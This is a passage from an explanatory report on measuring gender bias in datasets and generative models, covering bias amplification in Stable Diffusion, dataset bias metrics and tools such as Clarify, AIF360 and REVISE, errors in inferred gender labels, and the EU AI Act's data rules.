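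They also had no guidance, the step that pushes a picture harder towards its prompt. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) kept trained diffusion models fixed and changed only the settings used to generate pictures. They measured how often a picture followed the dataset's stereotype. In one set of faces, for example, nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men, so a picture of a young woman or an old man followed the stereotype. The pictures could be less stereotyped than the training data when guidance was weak, but were more stereotyped when it was strong.

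The number of steps the generator takes to turn noise into a picture had a similar effect. For the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the stereotyped share of Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with the number of steps. If that share counts men, women fell from about one lawyer in 20 to one in 77. Image quality soon stopped improving as steps were added, but the skew kept rising. The researchers suspect that using few steps introduces errors that allow rarer kinds of picture to appear.

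Strong guidance favours the typical case over the full range, like the rule that always answers "nurse". *δ* therefore depends on the model's settings as well as the model itself. A developer who measures it under one configuration can't assume that users with another will get the same result. Users often prefer strong guidance because it makes pictures match their prompts, so the popular settings may be the ones that exaggerate bias.

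### From data proportions to model behaviour

If models only copied their training data, a model's skew could be predicted from counts of that data. Girrbach and colleagues come closest to testing this at scale. For words such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they calculated the share of women in LAION-400M pictures whose captions used the word. They then had two early versions of Stable Diffusion draw 100 usable pictures for most of the words. The share of women in the training pictures predicted 63–64% of the variation between words in the generators' output.

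The remainder does not measure exaggeration. Some of it may come from indirect links, where a word rarely appears with women but often appears beside another word that is common with women. Some may come from the data, because Stable Diffusion learned from a LAION collection related to the one analyzed but larger. Replacing the straight-line fit with a curve raised the explained share by only one to three percentage points, so a simple tendency to exaggerate large skews more than small ones would explain little of the remainder.

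Comparing a model's outputs with the workforce also can't show whether the model copies or exaggerates its training data, because the comparison leaves that data out. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* found that image generators exaggerated the male skew in stereotypically male professions relative to labour statistics, but roughly matched those statistics in stereotypically female ones. Either pattern could have come from the training data.

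In June 2026, *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* listed the link between bias in training data and bias in models as an open problem. Researchers measure both, but they rarely connect the two through every stage of training. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in a profession exactly as often as they work in it. Matching that share in the training pictures isn't enough, and the paper reports that no known training method produces the desired result. Later stages, such as tuning a model on people's preferences, could strengthen a skew, preserve it or weaken it. Another open question in the paper is whether generated data compounds bias or "launders" it, making it harder to detect.

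The experiments on Stable Diffusion suggest that the answer depends on the prompt and settings. With the same training data, "a portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly images of men, while "a photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly images of women. Changing the settings also changed the proportions of men and women. A developer would have to specify the prompts and settings before anyone could work out the right proportion.

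### Why the experiments disagree

Taori and Hashimoto's formula depends on how far each model departs from its training data and how much human data is added each round. Most of the conflicting experiments differ in one or both of these.

Most of the digit chains that Wyllie and colleagues built used no human labels after the start, so nothing counteracted the skew. The classifiers did much better when half of the examples were real, as a multiplier of 2 would suggest. The 2026 biography experiment, in which the gap grew in most runs, also gave its models no complete human biographies after the start.

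In Zhang, Liang and colleagues' experiments on coloured digits, the average gaps didn't grow. The researchers kept all their original images and limited the number of generated ones, so the human share of the data never fell below a fixed level. This limits the skew for the same reason that new human labels do.

Chen and colleagues found no consistent growth in bias, but they gave Stable Diffusion the original captions as prompts. In the caption experiments, using the original captions reduced amplification to 0.68 points. If Chen and colleagues had used short prompts that named only an occupation, even their single round might have shown more bias.

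The formula describes shares, but the digit and biography experiments measured differences in error rates, which can change independently of shares. The formula also can't predict which group a collapsing generator will lose. Of these researchers, only Taori and Hashimoto measured the calibration error of their first model, so the explanation fits the other researchers' results but hasn't been tested on them.

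That measurement would also be useful outside the laboratory. Suppose an image generator exaggerates by 4.35 points, the estimate for Stable Diffusion with short prompts, and people's prompts stay the same. The skew of the generated pictures could eventually exceed that of human-made pictures by up to 5.7 points if 24% of each round's new pictures came from such generators, or by up to about 22 points if 80% did.

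## How tools measure demographic bias in a dataset

To find out whether a model exaggerates the skew in its training data, a developer first has to measure that skew. Mitchell, Luccioni and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Data*, treat this as a task in its own right and compare it to measuring an object's height, width and volume. Most tools follow the same procedure:

1. They read group labels that came with the dataset, or infer them from names, pronouns, captions or faces.
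2. They count how often each group appears, both overall and together with labels such as "surgeon".
3. They compare the counts with a baseline.
4. They report the result as a number, a chart or a list of the most unusual patterns.

The third step is difficult. *Representation Bias in Data* (2022), a survey of these methods, points out that the right comparison for a collection of pictures would be the real visual world. But that comparison requires a second dataset to represent the world, and that dataset could be biased too. Many tools avoid the problem by comparing groups within the same dataset.

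### Measures for labelled tables

The simplest input is a table with one row per person, one column for the group and one for the label. For example, a table might describe 800 men and 200 women, and label 240 of the men and 20 of the women as surgeons.

Amazon SageMaker Clarify, a service on Amazon's cloud platform, calculates eight measures for such tables, which Amazon Web Services' *Pre-training Bias Metrics* lists. Only one of them ignores the labels and considers just the size of the groups. Amazon Web Services' *Class Imbalance (CI)* defines it as:

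(men − women) / (men + women) = (800 − 200) / 1,000 = 0.6

Class imbalance ranges from −1 (only women) to 1 (only men), and 0 means equal numbers. IdenProf, where 80.6% of the people are male, has a class imbalance of about 0.61. Oracle's toolkit uses the same formula, according to its *mlm_insights.core.metrics.bias_and_fairness package*.

The *difference in proportions of labels* compares how common a label is in each group. In the example, 30% of the men and 10% of the women are surgeons, so the formula in Amazon Web Services' *Difference in Proportions of Labels (DPL)* gives:

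240/800 − 20/200 = 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20

The demographic parity difference, applied to a dataset's labels instead of a model's answers, is the difference between the shares of two groups that have a given label. It can reveal a stereotype that class imbalance doesn't show. In AffectNet, a collection of faces labelled by emotion, class imbalance by gender is almost zero, but 12.7% of the men and 4.9% of the women are labelled "angry", a difference of about 0.08.

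A *divergence* compares the whole mix of labels in two groups, which is useful when people can have any of 28 occupations. The best-known one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each label, it multiplies the label's share in the first group by the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' shares, and then it adds up the results. With only two labels, "surgeon" and "not a surgeon", the formula in Amazon Web Services' *Kullback-Leibler Divergence (KL)* gives:

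0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) ≈ 0.15 nats

Nats are the units that result from using natural logarithms. A score of zero means that both groups have the same mix of labels, and the score has no upper limit. For comparison, a set of loan decisions that approved 80% of one group and 30% of another would score 0.53.

Swapping the groups changes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in this example from 0.15 to 0.12. The divergence is also infinite if the first group has a label that nobody in the second group has, so a table with no female surgeons has no usable score. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each group with the average of the two, and in the example it is about 0.03. A reader who sees only a "divergence" of 0.03 could easily think the dataset was nearly balanced, so the score has to be reported with the name of the measure.

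*Pointwise mutual information* is common in tools for text. It compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Women are 20% of the people in the example and surgeons are 26%, so chance alone would produce 52 female surgeons (20% × 26% × 1,000). The table has 20:

log₂(20/52) ≈ −1.38 bits

A negative score means the two terms occur together less often than they would by chance. The score for "man" and "surgeon" is slightly positive, at about 0.21 bits.

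### The baseline in each formula

Each of these formulas compares the data with a built-in baseline. Class imbalance uses equal shares, the difference in proportions and the divergences use the other group's figures, and pointwise mutual information uses the co-occurrence expected by chance. If the table had 208 male and 52 female surgeons, the last three kinds of measure would all be zero, because 26% of the men and 26% of the women would be surgeons, but women would be only 20% of the surgeons.

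That happens to match women's share of US surgeons in 2023, so it might satisfy a developer aiming for workforce statistics, but it would not satisfy one aiming for equal shares. But if half of the 260 surgeons were women, 65% of the women in the table and 16% of the men would be surgeons, and the difference in proportions would be −0.49. A developer therefore can't bring every measure to zero by changing labels alone, and would have to add women or remove men.

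Factors that affect both gender and occupation can also produce a difference. Suppose all the surgeons in the example came from a directory of 480 male and 40 female doctors, and half of the men and half of the women are surgeons. The difference within the directory is then zero. The overall difference is 0.20 because women are rarer in the directory than elsewhere in the table. For this situation, Clarify includes *conditional demographic disparity*, which compares outcomes within subgroups as well as overall.

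IBM's open-source toolkit AI Fairness 360, or AIF360, calculates similar measures. Its *statistical parity difference* subtracts the advantaged group's rate from the disadvantaged group's, the reverse of Clarify's order, so it gives −0.20 for the same table. Its *disparate impact*, the ratio used in the 80% rule, divides the rates instead, which gives 0.10/0.30, or about 0.33. The toolkit also has a measure called *consistency*, which does not use groups. It checks whether each person's label matches the labels of the most similar records.

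Amazon Web Services advises users to choose a measure that suits the application, since each one reflects a different idea of fairness. It notes that a large difference in labels isn't always a problem. In a table of surgeons, a difference may simply show who works in surgery, while in a table of loan decisions it may show discrimination that a model would learn to repeat.

### REVISE

Image datasets are harder to measure than tables because a photograph labeled "person" and "musical instrument" shows much more than those two labels describe. In *REVISE*, Wang, Narayanan and Russakovsky introduced a tool for examining image datasets, which Princeton University released in 2020. A user supplies the images and any existing annotations, and the tool looks for unusual patterns using three kinds of analysis. The user doesn't have to specify which biases to look for.

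| Analysis | Annotations it needs | Example of a finding | Suggested action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | A label for each object and, for some measures, a box around it | 77% of the aeroplanes in COCO are in the largest of five size bands | Search for aeroplanes with mountains or desert, where they tend to look smaller |
| People | A gender label or other group label for each person | Men appear more often outdoors with sports equipment, and women indoors with kitchen objects | Collect more pictures of women with sports equipment outdoors, and the reverse for men |
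| Geography | The country or coordinates where someone took each picture | In about 47% of the 196 countries in a Flickr collection, visitors seem to have taken most of the pictures | Collect more pictures by local people |

The object analysis counts objects, measures their size, and records which ones appear together and in what kinds of scene. It treats people as objects too. In COCO, a person appears in 43% of the images that contain food, 15% of those with broccoli, and 56% of those with hot dogs. A model trained on these images could learn to associate hot dogs with people. The tool also finds objects that annotators labelled twice under different names, such as "bagel" and "doughnut", which would otherwise distort the counts.

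The analysis of people goes beyond counting who appears with what. In OpenImages, a large collection of annotated photographs, women and men appear about equally often with organs, the musical instrument. To find out whether they are playing them, REVISE estimates how close each person is to the object:

distance between their centres / √(area of the person × area of the object)

The areas help to correct for how near the camera was. By this measure, men were closer to the organs than women were. In the pictures, the men were usually playing them, while the women were often just in the same room, a difference that an audit of counts alone would have missed.

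Another test checks whether pictures show women and men differently with the same object. The tool converts each scene into a list of numbers and trains a simple classifier to tell the women's pictures from the men's. If the classifier does much better than one trained on shuffled gender labels, the two sets of pictures differ. In pictures with flowers, the men were mostly in formal, official settings, and the women were in staged scenes or paintings. In pictures with sports uniforms, men tended to be playing outdoor sports such as baseball, while women were playing indoor sports or wearing swimsuits.

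REVISE can also examine the gender labels. The researchers selected people who covered fewer than 1,000 pixels or whose faces a detector couldn't find, since nobody could reliably tell their gender from the picture. Annotators had labelled 77% of them male in COCO and 69% in a sample of 100,000 OpenImages images. The ratio of male to female labels was 2.9 to 1 on sports fields and in parks, but only 1.2 to 1 in places for shopping and dining. The annotators therefore seem to have guessed gender from the surroundings.

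The researchers conclude that annotators treat "male" as the default. The COCO figure is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because about 71% of the people with gender labels in that dataset are men. If the hidden people had the same gender mix as the rest, the share that annotators labelled male was only about 6 percentage points too high. A better objection is that these labels have no sound basis, whatever their proportions. The researchers recommend removing them and giving annotators clearer instructions.

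The geographical analysis used YFCC100m, a collection of Flickr photographs. The tool compares how common a tag is in one country with how common it is elsewhere. "Wildlife" was 86 times as common in pictures of Kiribati as elsewhere, and "mosque" was 30 times as common in pictures of Iran. The collection didn't record which photographers were visitors, so the researchers inferred this from the language and content of the tags. A British tourist in Australia could therefore count as a local, which makes the 47% figure a rough estimate.

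REVISE gives its most specific advice about objects, ranking pairs of search terms by how likely they are to bring in the missing kind of picture. For example, pictures of furniture in snow would add a lot of variety but are rare, so searching for furniture on sports fields is more practical. Its advice on gender is more general. Dataset makers can collect more of what is missing, and people who train models can check, before releasing a model, whether it has learned the skew.

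The tool does not label patterns as harmful, and neither do its makers. Wang and her colleagues see a conflict between showing the world as it is and showing it as people think it should be, and they don't assume that equal shares are right for every object. An extended version of the paper, *REVISE* by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), adds analyses for ordered categories such as age bands and skin tones. It also emphasises that the tool runs on the user's own computer, so a company can check private data before publishing or training on it.

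### Tools for large collections of text and captions

Annotating every person in a large collection is expensive, so some tools count words people have already written. Google's Know Your Data lets users explore well-known image datasets in a web browser. *A Dataset Exploration Case Study with Know Your Data* (Díaz and Denton, 2021) used it on COCO Captions, which has five human-written captions for each of over 300,000 images.

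The tool divides the number of times two words occur together by the number expected by chance, the same ratio that pointwise mutual information is based on. Díaz and Denton searched for words containing "-ing" to find activities. "Shopping" and "cooking" were linked with women, and "skateboarding", "surfing" and "snowboarding" with men. "Attractive" occurred with words for men 12 times, compared with about 60 expected by chance, a ratio of 0.2. Its ratio with words for women was 2.62.

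The two findings require different remedies. A developer could collect more pictures of women skateboarding, but adding pictures of men wouldn't stop annotators from calling mainly women attractive. Díaz and Denton suggest giving caption writers guidelines for describing people.

Users can also click on a result to see the pictures behind it, which can change how they interpret it. The words "old" and "running" rarely occurred together, which suggested that older people were missing from active scenes. When Díaz and Denton opened the pictures that matched both words, they found several locomotives and no older people.

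The Data Measurements Tool, described in Hugging Face's *Introducing the 🤗 Data Measurements Tool* (2021), analyses text datasets. It counts missing values, duplicates and labels, and groups similar passages together. To help users find stereotypes, it calculates the pointwise mutual information between other words and a list of terms for gender and sexual orientation. It then divides each score by the largest value possible for a pair that rare, which gives a result between −1 and 1 and lets users compare rare words with common ones. In the example table, the score for women and surgeons is about −0.24.

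Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and models, designed the tool for people who can't write code, including experts from other disciplines. The first version covered only a few English datasets. Its makers also chose the identity terms, so users who wanted to examine a group missing from the list had to wait for a later version.

Meta's Gender-GAP pipeline covers far more languages with a much simpler method. Muller, Alastruey and colleagues (*The Gender-GAP Pipeline*, 2023) began with about ten English nouns for each of three classes: feminine ("woman", "mother"), masculine ("man", "father") and unspecified ("person", "parent"). Native speakers translated them to produce lists for 55 languages. The software splits a text into words, counts those on each list and divides each count by the total number of words. The sentence "My mother was a nurse" adds one to the feminine count because it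 contains "mother".

Muller and colleagues ran it on 100,000 documents from Common Crawl in each language. Averaged over the languages, there were 26 masculine and 21 feminine nouns per 10,000 words. In English, the rates were almost equal, at 11.5 and 12. The skew also depended on the kind of text. In a set of translated news documents, 30 of 45 languages, including English, had more masculine than feminine nouns.

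Grammar may explain part of the masculine lean. The Spanish word "abuelos" can mean grandfathers or grandparents of any gender, and the pipeline counts it as both masculine and unspecified. Spanish, French, Catalan and Italian are among the languages that leaned masculine in all three datasets the researchers tested. In some of these languages, such plurals could raise the masculine count even when they refer to mixed groups.

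Counting so few nouns makes the method fast and its results easy to compare between languages, but only about 12% of the Common Crawl documents contained any of them. The lists leave out pronouns and occupations. A biography like those in *Bias in Bios* that calls a surgeon "she" throughout would add nothing to the feminine count unless it also contained a listed noun such as "daughter" or "mother". The pipeline therefore measures whether texts mention women and men, but can't show which jobs the texts associate with each.

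### Labelling by vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can supply labels that a dataset lacks. *GELDA* (2023) describes a tool in which a language model suggests attributes to check and a vision-language model then labels the pictures. Unlike REVISE, the tool doesn't depend on existing annotations, but it works best on datasets about one kind of subject, such as faces.

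Girrbach and colleagues used a related approach on a much larger scale to label the people in LAION-400M:

1. A detector drew a box around each person, about 277 million in all. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. That left about 200 million.
2. Three vision-language models labelled a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear.
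3. The researchers selected 100,000 boxes on which the models agreed, with equal numbers for each answer. "Mixed" was rare, so they accepted some boxes there on which only two models agreed.
4. They trained a separate classifier on this selection and ran it on all the boxes.

A classifier that can only answer "female" or "male" has to guess when someone's back is turned, so the new classifier can also answer "mixed" or "unclear". It was right for 97.2% of the boxes held back from the selection, but most of those were easy cases because three models had already agreed on them. On two other datasets, where it had to choose between female and male, it was right 95% and 90% of the time.

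Two people also labelled 648 of the images. The classifier never labelled someone female whom they had labelled male, or the reverse. But it sometimes assigned a gender, apparently based on clothing, to someone they had labelled "unclear", even when most of the person was hidden. COCO's annotators seem to have made the same kind of guess.

Labels for race and ethnicity were much less certain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the classifier's agreement with the two people averaged 0.64, and the two people's agreement with each other was only 0.65. A better classifier would not help much, because viewers disagree about which category many people belong to. Girrbach and colleagues release these labels only on request, to people who acknowledge the ethical problems of assigning identities from appearance.

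### Which tools are still maintained

Developers have stopped or nearly stopped working on most of the older tools. Amazon closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026. Amazon Web Services' *Clarify availability change* says that existing customers can keep using it and that security work will continue, but that no new features are planned. It advises everyone else to calculate the measures with ordinary data-analysis software, since the measures are published formulas that need only counts.

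Many people still use AIF360, but it is rarely updated. A 2022 release added class imbalance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence to its metrics. The latest version, 0.6.1, came out in April 2024, according to Snyk's *aif360*, and the package index DepScope still listed it as the latest in May 2026. Ecosyste.ms' *aif360* counted 210 open issues and only two code changes in a year, but more than 21,000 downloads in a month.

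The code for REVISE last changed in August 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms. The repository for Know Your Data's website and documentation was last updated in October 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Know Your Data*, and Google has archived it. The public demo of the Data Measurements Tool was not working in September 2025, when Hugging Face's *data-measurements-tool* showed a build error.

This matters less for the simple measures than for the image tools. Anyone with a spreadsheet can calculate class imbalance, and Gender-GAP's word lists would be useful even without its software. REVISE is harder to replace, because it combines many analyses and relies on other developers' models to recognise scenes and detect faces. The newer work on automatic labelling provides better labels, but someone still has to choose what to count and which baseline to use.

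### What a datasheet adds

A count shows how many women a dataset contains, but not why. To address this, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) that the maker of every dataset publish a document about it. They borrowed the idea from the electronics industry, where each component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics, test results and recommended uses.

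The dataset's maker answers a standard set of questions. *A Capability Maturity Model for Urban Dataset Meta-data* (2024) reproduces many of them, including who paid for the dataset, whether it is a sample of a larger set, and who collected it and how much they earned. For datasets about people, *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists further questions, such as whether the dataset identifies groups by gender or race, whether the information came from the people themselves, and whether they knew it was being collected.

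The answers can change how a user interprets the same numbers. If the table of 1,000 people came from a complete list of a hospital's staff, the 20 female surgeons would be all the female surgeons who work there, and the skew would reflect the hospital's actual staff. If the table came from the first 1,000 results of a web search, the skew could come from the search engine, and a different search might reduce it. The class imbalance is 0.6 in both cases. IdenProf's datasheet was useful because Olafenwa recorded that the search had returned more pictures of men.

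A datasheet can also explain what the labels mean. The label "woman" might come from a person's own answer, a pronoun in a biography or a classifier's guess from a face, and the labels alone don't show which. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that datasheets record how the makers filled in missing values, so that later users don't have to work it out. It argues that organisations should not accept any training dataset into their registries without a datasheet.

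The section on collection is a natural place to name the model that generated any of the data, the prompts and the share of examples it produced. If a developer balances the surgeons in *Bias in Bios* by adding generated biographies of women, every measure of gender balance for surgeons improves. Without documentation, the next user would not know that a model wrote most of the women's biographies.

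Datasheets depend on what their makers know and are willing to disclose, though. Someone who scrapes captions from the web can describe the scraping accurately without knowing which captions a model wrote or how the captions describe women. Wang and her co-authors built REVISE partly because nobody can review millions of images by hand for a datasheet. A maker could run a tool first and include the counts in the datasheet, along with the baseline and the source of the group labels.

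## What the measurement tools miss

A count of the women in a dataset is only as accurate as the gender labels it uses. When a model guesses those labels from faces, it may misclassify one gender more often than the other, which skews the count.

### Errors in inferred gender

Wyllie and colleagues used a gender classifier that was about as accurate as the one in Pew's search audit (88%), but its accuracy differed by 10.4 percentage points between the best- and worst-classified demographic groups. Their race classifier did far worse, with correct results for about 80% of white people and 45% of everyone else.

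Error rates can also differ between women and men. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, tested two vision-language models on photographs of people who had stated their pronouns. One model, BLIP-2, got the pronoun wrong about five times as often for people who use "she" as for people who use "he".

Let *p* be the true share of women in a dataset, *a* the share of women whom a classifier labels as men, and *b* the share of men whom it labels as women. The measured share of women is:

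*p* × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Suppose the classifier mislabels 10% of women and 2% of men, the same five-to-one ratio.

| True share of women | Measured share | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8% | +0.8 |
| 50% | 46.0% | −4.0 |
| 90% | 81.2% | −8.8 |

The error is small for surgeons and large for nurses, so a dataset that matched the workforce exactly would seem to have too few female nurses. In a balanced dataset, the 4-point error is about as large as the gaps in the image search audits, although two of those audits used human labellers.

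A developer who knows both error rates can reverse the formula, much as researchers correct for the mistakes of AI-text detectors. But the rates have to come from pictures similar to the ones being measured. CLIP, the other model in the test, often misgendered people whose hairstyles didn't fit gender stereotypes, such as men with long hair. Its error rate on office portraits may therefore not predict its error rate on pictures of soldiers or swimmers.

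CLIP could also leave gender unspecified, which it did for 69% of people who use "he" and 38% of those who use "she". If a tool counted only the people CLIP labeled with a gender, and all those labels were correct, a balanced dataset would seem to be two thirds women. BLIP-2 errs in the opposite direction, so no single correction works for every model.

Names are also an unreliable guide to gender. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in the United States, so a list of names from one country can mislabel people from another.

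A tool with only two gender categories either puts nonbinary people in one of them or leaves them out. It can't measure how many there are or how well a model works for them. An "unclear" category helps when a person is hidden or facing away, but even a clear photograph doesn't show how someone identifies. Xiang and colleagues add that wrong guesses can entrench stereotypes and cause psychological harm to the people pictured.

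### Labels from the people pictured

The photographs in that test come from the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), built by researchers at Sony AI. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. To avoid guessing, the researchers asked participants to state their own pronouns, age and ancestry. They asked for pronouns, which the dataset groups into six categories, instead of gender identity because pronouns are usually more public. All participants consented to this use of their images and can withdraw them at any time without losing their payment.

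Developers can use FHIBE to measure how often a gender classifier contradicts people's own answers. Its detailed annotations can also help explain why a model works better for one group than another. Face detectors, for example, worked better for people who use "she" than for people who use "he". For one detector, an important reason was that people who use "he" were more often bald. A developer who knew only how many women and men were in the test would probably have looked for a different cause.

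The approach is too expensive for large training datasets. The researchers paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images, or $10.75 each, and kept just over a third of them. Quality checks, legal work and a data platform cost about $450,000 more, which brings the total to roughly $74 per image kept. Even at $10.75 per image, a dataset the size of LAION-400M, which has 400 million images, would cost $4.3 billion.

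FHIBE's images are also easier for models than typical web images, because the people in them tend to be centred and near the camera. Models performed better on FHIBE than on scraped datasets in many tasks. A classifier's error rate on FHIBE therefore probably underestimates its error rate on web images.

Self-reported labels can be false if someone submits pictures of another person. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 suspicious images, then searched online by hand for pictures of 400 of the remaining participants. They found pictures of 14 and removed those participants too. A few dozen similar cases may remain among the participants they didn't check, although a picture that appears online isn't necessarily fraudulent.

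### Scores that change with the sample

FHIBE has a median of nine images for each combination of age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, too few to estimate an error rate reliably. Even a dataset of thousands of people can have too few images per combination.

In *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, Jourdan, Risser and colleagues (2023) trained more than 200 models on samples of *Bias in Bios*. They drew 50 samples at each of four sizes, from 10,000 to 120,000 biographies. Each sample kept the full dataset's share of women and men in each occupation, and the models had the same design and settings. Differences between models trained on samples of the same size therefore came mostly from which biographies each sample happened to include.

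The smallest samples contained 51 female surgeons, about 15 of them in the test portion, so changing one prediction moves the women's true positive rate by more than 6 percentage points. In most of these samples the gap was against women, but in some it was against men. A company that trained one model on one such sample could therefore find a gap against either women or men.

The researchers compared the true positive rate gap, the demographic parity difference and the *predictive parity gap*. The last compares how often the classifier is right when it labels a woman a surgeon and when it labels a man one.

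These measures gave conflicting results when the researchers neutralised the gendered words by changing every first name to "Camille" and giving everyone the same pronouns and titles. For surgeons, the true positive rate gap and the demographic parity difference shrank, but the predictive parity gap grew.

This happened because the models now labelled more women as surgeons, some of them wrongly. Suppose there are 100 female surgeons. A classifier first labels 70 women as surgeons and is right about 60 of them, then labels 90 and is right about 68. The women's true positive rate rises from 60% to 68%, but the share of correct labels falls from 86% to 76%. If the men's figures stay at 75% and 88%, the gap in true positive rates shrinks from 15 points to 7, while the gap in the share of correct labels grows from 2 to 12. Whether the change is an improvement depends on whether missing a surgeon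 or wrongly labelling someone as a surgeon does more harm.

Jourdan and colleagues recommend the demographic parity difference for small datasets because it varied least. However, this measure ignores whether predictions are correct, so a stable score is little use to a developer checking whether the classifier overlooks female surgeons. The researchers also recommend reporting several measures and training enough models to show how much each one varies, which is more widely useful advice.

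The choice of test dataset can reverse a result. Xiang and colleagues found that models that detect people in images worked better for darker skin tones on FHIBE, but better for lighter ones on FACET, a dataset whose labels don't come from the people pictured. For one detector, they traced much of the difference to how much of each person was visible. Among people who were mostly visible, its accuracy didn't differ significantly by skin tone.

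### Gender in the rest of the picture

Most tools count people, but a model learns from everything in an image. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2023), Meister, Zhao and colleagues tested how much of an image is related to gender. They repeatedly removed information from the images in COCO and OpenImages, each time training a new classifier to predict the gender label from what was left. They scored each classifier by how often it rated a random image of a woman as more likely to be labeled female than a random image of a man, so guessing would score 50%.

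| What the classifier received | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% | – |
| The person's outline, filled in white on black | 74.8% | – |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% | 63.0% |
| The picture reduced to 7 × 7 pixels | 59.2% | 63.9% |
| Only the average red, green and blue values | 58.0% | 59.1% |

A classifier given only three numbers for a picture's average colour could tell pictures of men from pictures of women better than by guessing. The researchers think this is because many pictures of men show grassy sports fields, while many of women are close-ups of people with lighter skin. Reducing COCO pictures to 28 × 28 pixels and removing the colour lowered the score to 51.9%, so at that size the classifier had depended mainly on colour.

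Balancing the numbers of women and men doesn't remove these patterns. Meister and colleagues repeated the tests in which they covered the person or the background, this time using balanced versions of the datasets, and got similar results. A balanced dataset would have a class imbalance of zero, but a model trained on it could still learn to associate kitchens with women.

Hiding the person in an image doesn't remove all the information about gender. Some methods try to make a model ignore gender by obscuring the relevant parts of the image. In one popular method, 76.8% of the information removed came from the scene, not the person. Removing everything related to gender would also remove objects that the model needs to recognise.

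The effect on fairness is less certain. A score of 58% is only slightly better than guessing, and the researchers don't claim that every such pattern makes a model work worse for one gender. REVISE can also find some of these patterns, such as differences in setting or in distance from an object, but only the kinds that its analyses cover.

The experiment also gives reason to distrust gender classifiers. If a classifier has learned from backgrounds as well as people, it may label an ambiguous figure on a football pitch as a man because of the grass. An audit that uses this classifier would then exaggerate the link between men and sport.

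### From a dataset's score to a model's behaviour

Developers measure datasets partly to predict what a model will do, and the experiments on AffectNet and LAION-400M are good evidence that the measurements help. In LAION-400M, the share of women in the training pictures for a word predicted 63–64% of the variation in Stable Diffusion's output.

Training data can be used to identify which words are likely to produce skewed pictures, but not to predict the result for one word accurately. If the share of women in the output has a standard deviation of 20 points across words, predictions from the training data would typically be off by about 12 points. A developer who wanted women in 20% of the pictures of surgeons could easily get 8% or 32%. The prompt and the guidance setting can also shift the result, and a score for the dataset can't reflect them.

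Before training a language model, developers can predict its average prediction error fairly well from its size and the amount of computing power. Biderman and colleagues point out that no comparable theory connects the make-up of a dataset to a model's bias, so developers correct bias by trial and error. They also cite evidence that bias from a model's initial, general training survives later training on a narrower dataset. A company could therefore adapt an existing model with perfectly balanced biographies and still get a biased classifier, even though an audit of the company's own dataset would find nothing wrong.

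Dataset measures help find likely problems and decide what data to collect, but they can't show that a model treats women and men equally. That requires testing the model itself with the prompts and settings that people will use.

### Damage hidden by a model's labels

A test of the model can also mislead if another model produced the answer key. Wyllie and colleagues demonstrated this with a chain of classifiers for coloured handwritten digits, each trained on its predecessor's labels. They scored every classifier against both the original labels and the labels its predecessor gave to the same test images.

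The classifiers appeared nearly 100% accurate when measured against their predecessors' labels. Their equalised odds difference also looked small, averaging less than 6 points in each generation. But when measured against the original labels, their accuracy kept falling and the difference grew to more than 20 points.

Small changes add up in this way because each model is compared with the one before it. In the earlier example, where each classifier misses 2% of the female surgeons its predecessor recognised, every comparison would show a loss of only 2%, even after the total loss had passed 50%.

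In the chains where the image generators changed too, the previous classifier's labels also gave misleading figures for the balance of classes and groups. A developer who compares each new version of a dataset only with the previous one could be misled in the same way. If women's share falls by one percentage point each time, every report shows a small change, but the total loss after ten versions is 10 points.

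A fixed set of examples with human labels prevents this, provided developers keep it out of training and test every model generation on it. The set will gradually become dated, so developers also need new human-labelled examples.

### Detection and records of origin

The counting tools treat biographies written by people and by models as the same kind of example. A detector could separate them so that a developer can measure each group separately.

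Suppose a dataset has 1,000 biographies of surgeons. People wrote 760, of which 20% describe women, and AI wrote 240, of which 10% do. Overall, 17.6% of the biographies describe women, but that figure doesn't show that the AI text is more skewed. Now suppose a detector finds 72.5% of the AI biographies and wrongly flags 4.5% of the human ones, as the main detector in the study of Common Crawl did on English text. It would flag about 208 biographies, and 11.6% of those would describe women, compared with 19.2% of the rest. The detector's errors narrow the difference, but a developer would still notice it.

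Detectors are much less useful for labels. A label such as "surgeon" or "female" is the same word whether a model or a person wrote it, so it doesn't show which one did. A detector also can't show how many earlier models influenced a text.

Provenance records, which document where data came from, can fill these gaps. For each example, a record could list the source, the date, and the model that generated the text or label. A developer could then exclude labels from earlier versions of the same model, or calculate how much of the new data comes from humans, which determines how far a skew can grow. Wyllie and colleagues suggest borrowing from archivists, who have established rules for describing where their material came from.

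These records have to begin when someone creates the material, because they are hard to reconstruct later. The EU's AI Act now requires part of this. Companies whose AI systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable form. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gave systems already on the market until 2 December. The marks could help developers identify generated pictures in future scrapes if the marks survive copying and editing, but they don't help with older material.

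### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's rules on biased data apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including recruitment software. Article 10 requires the companies that develop these systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take steps to detect, prevent and correct such biases. According to a recital, these biases matter especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

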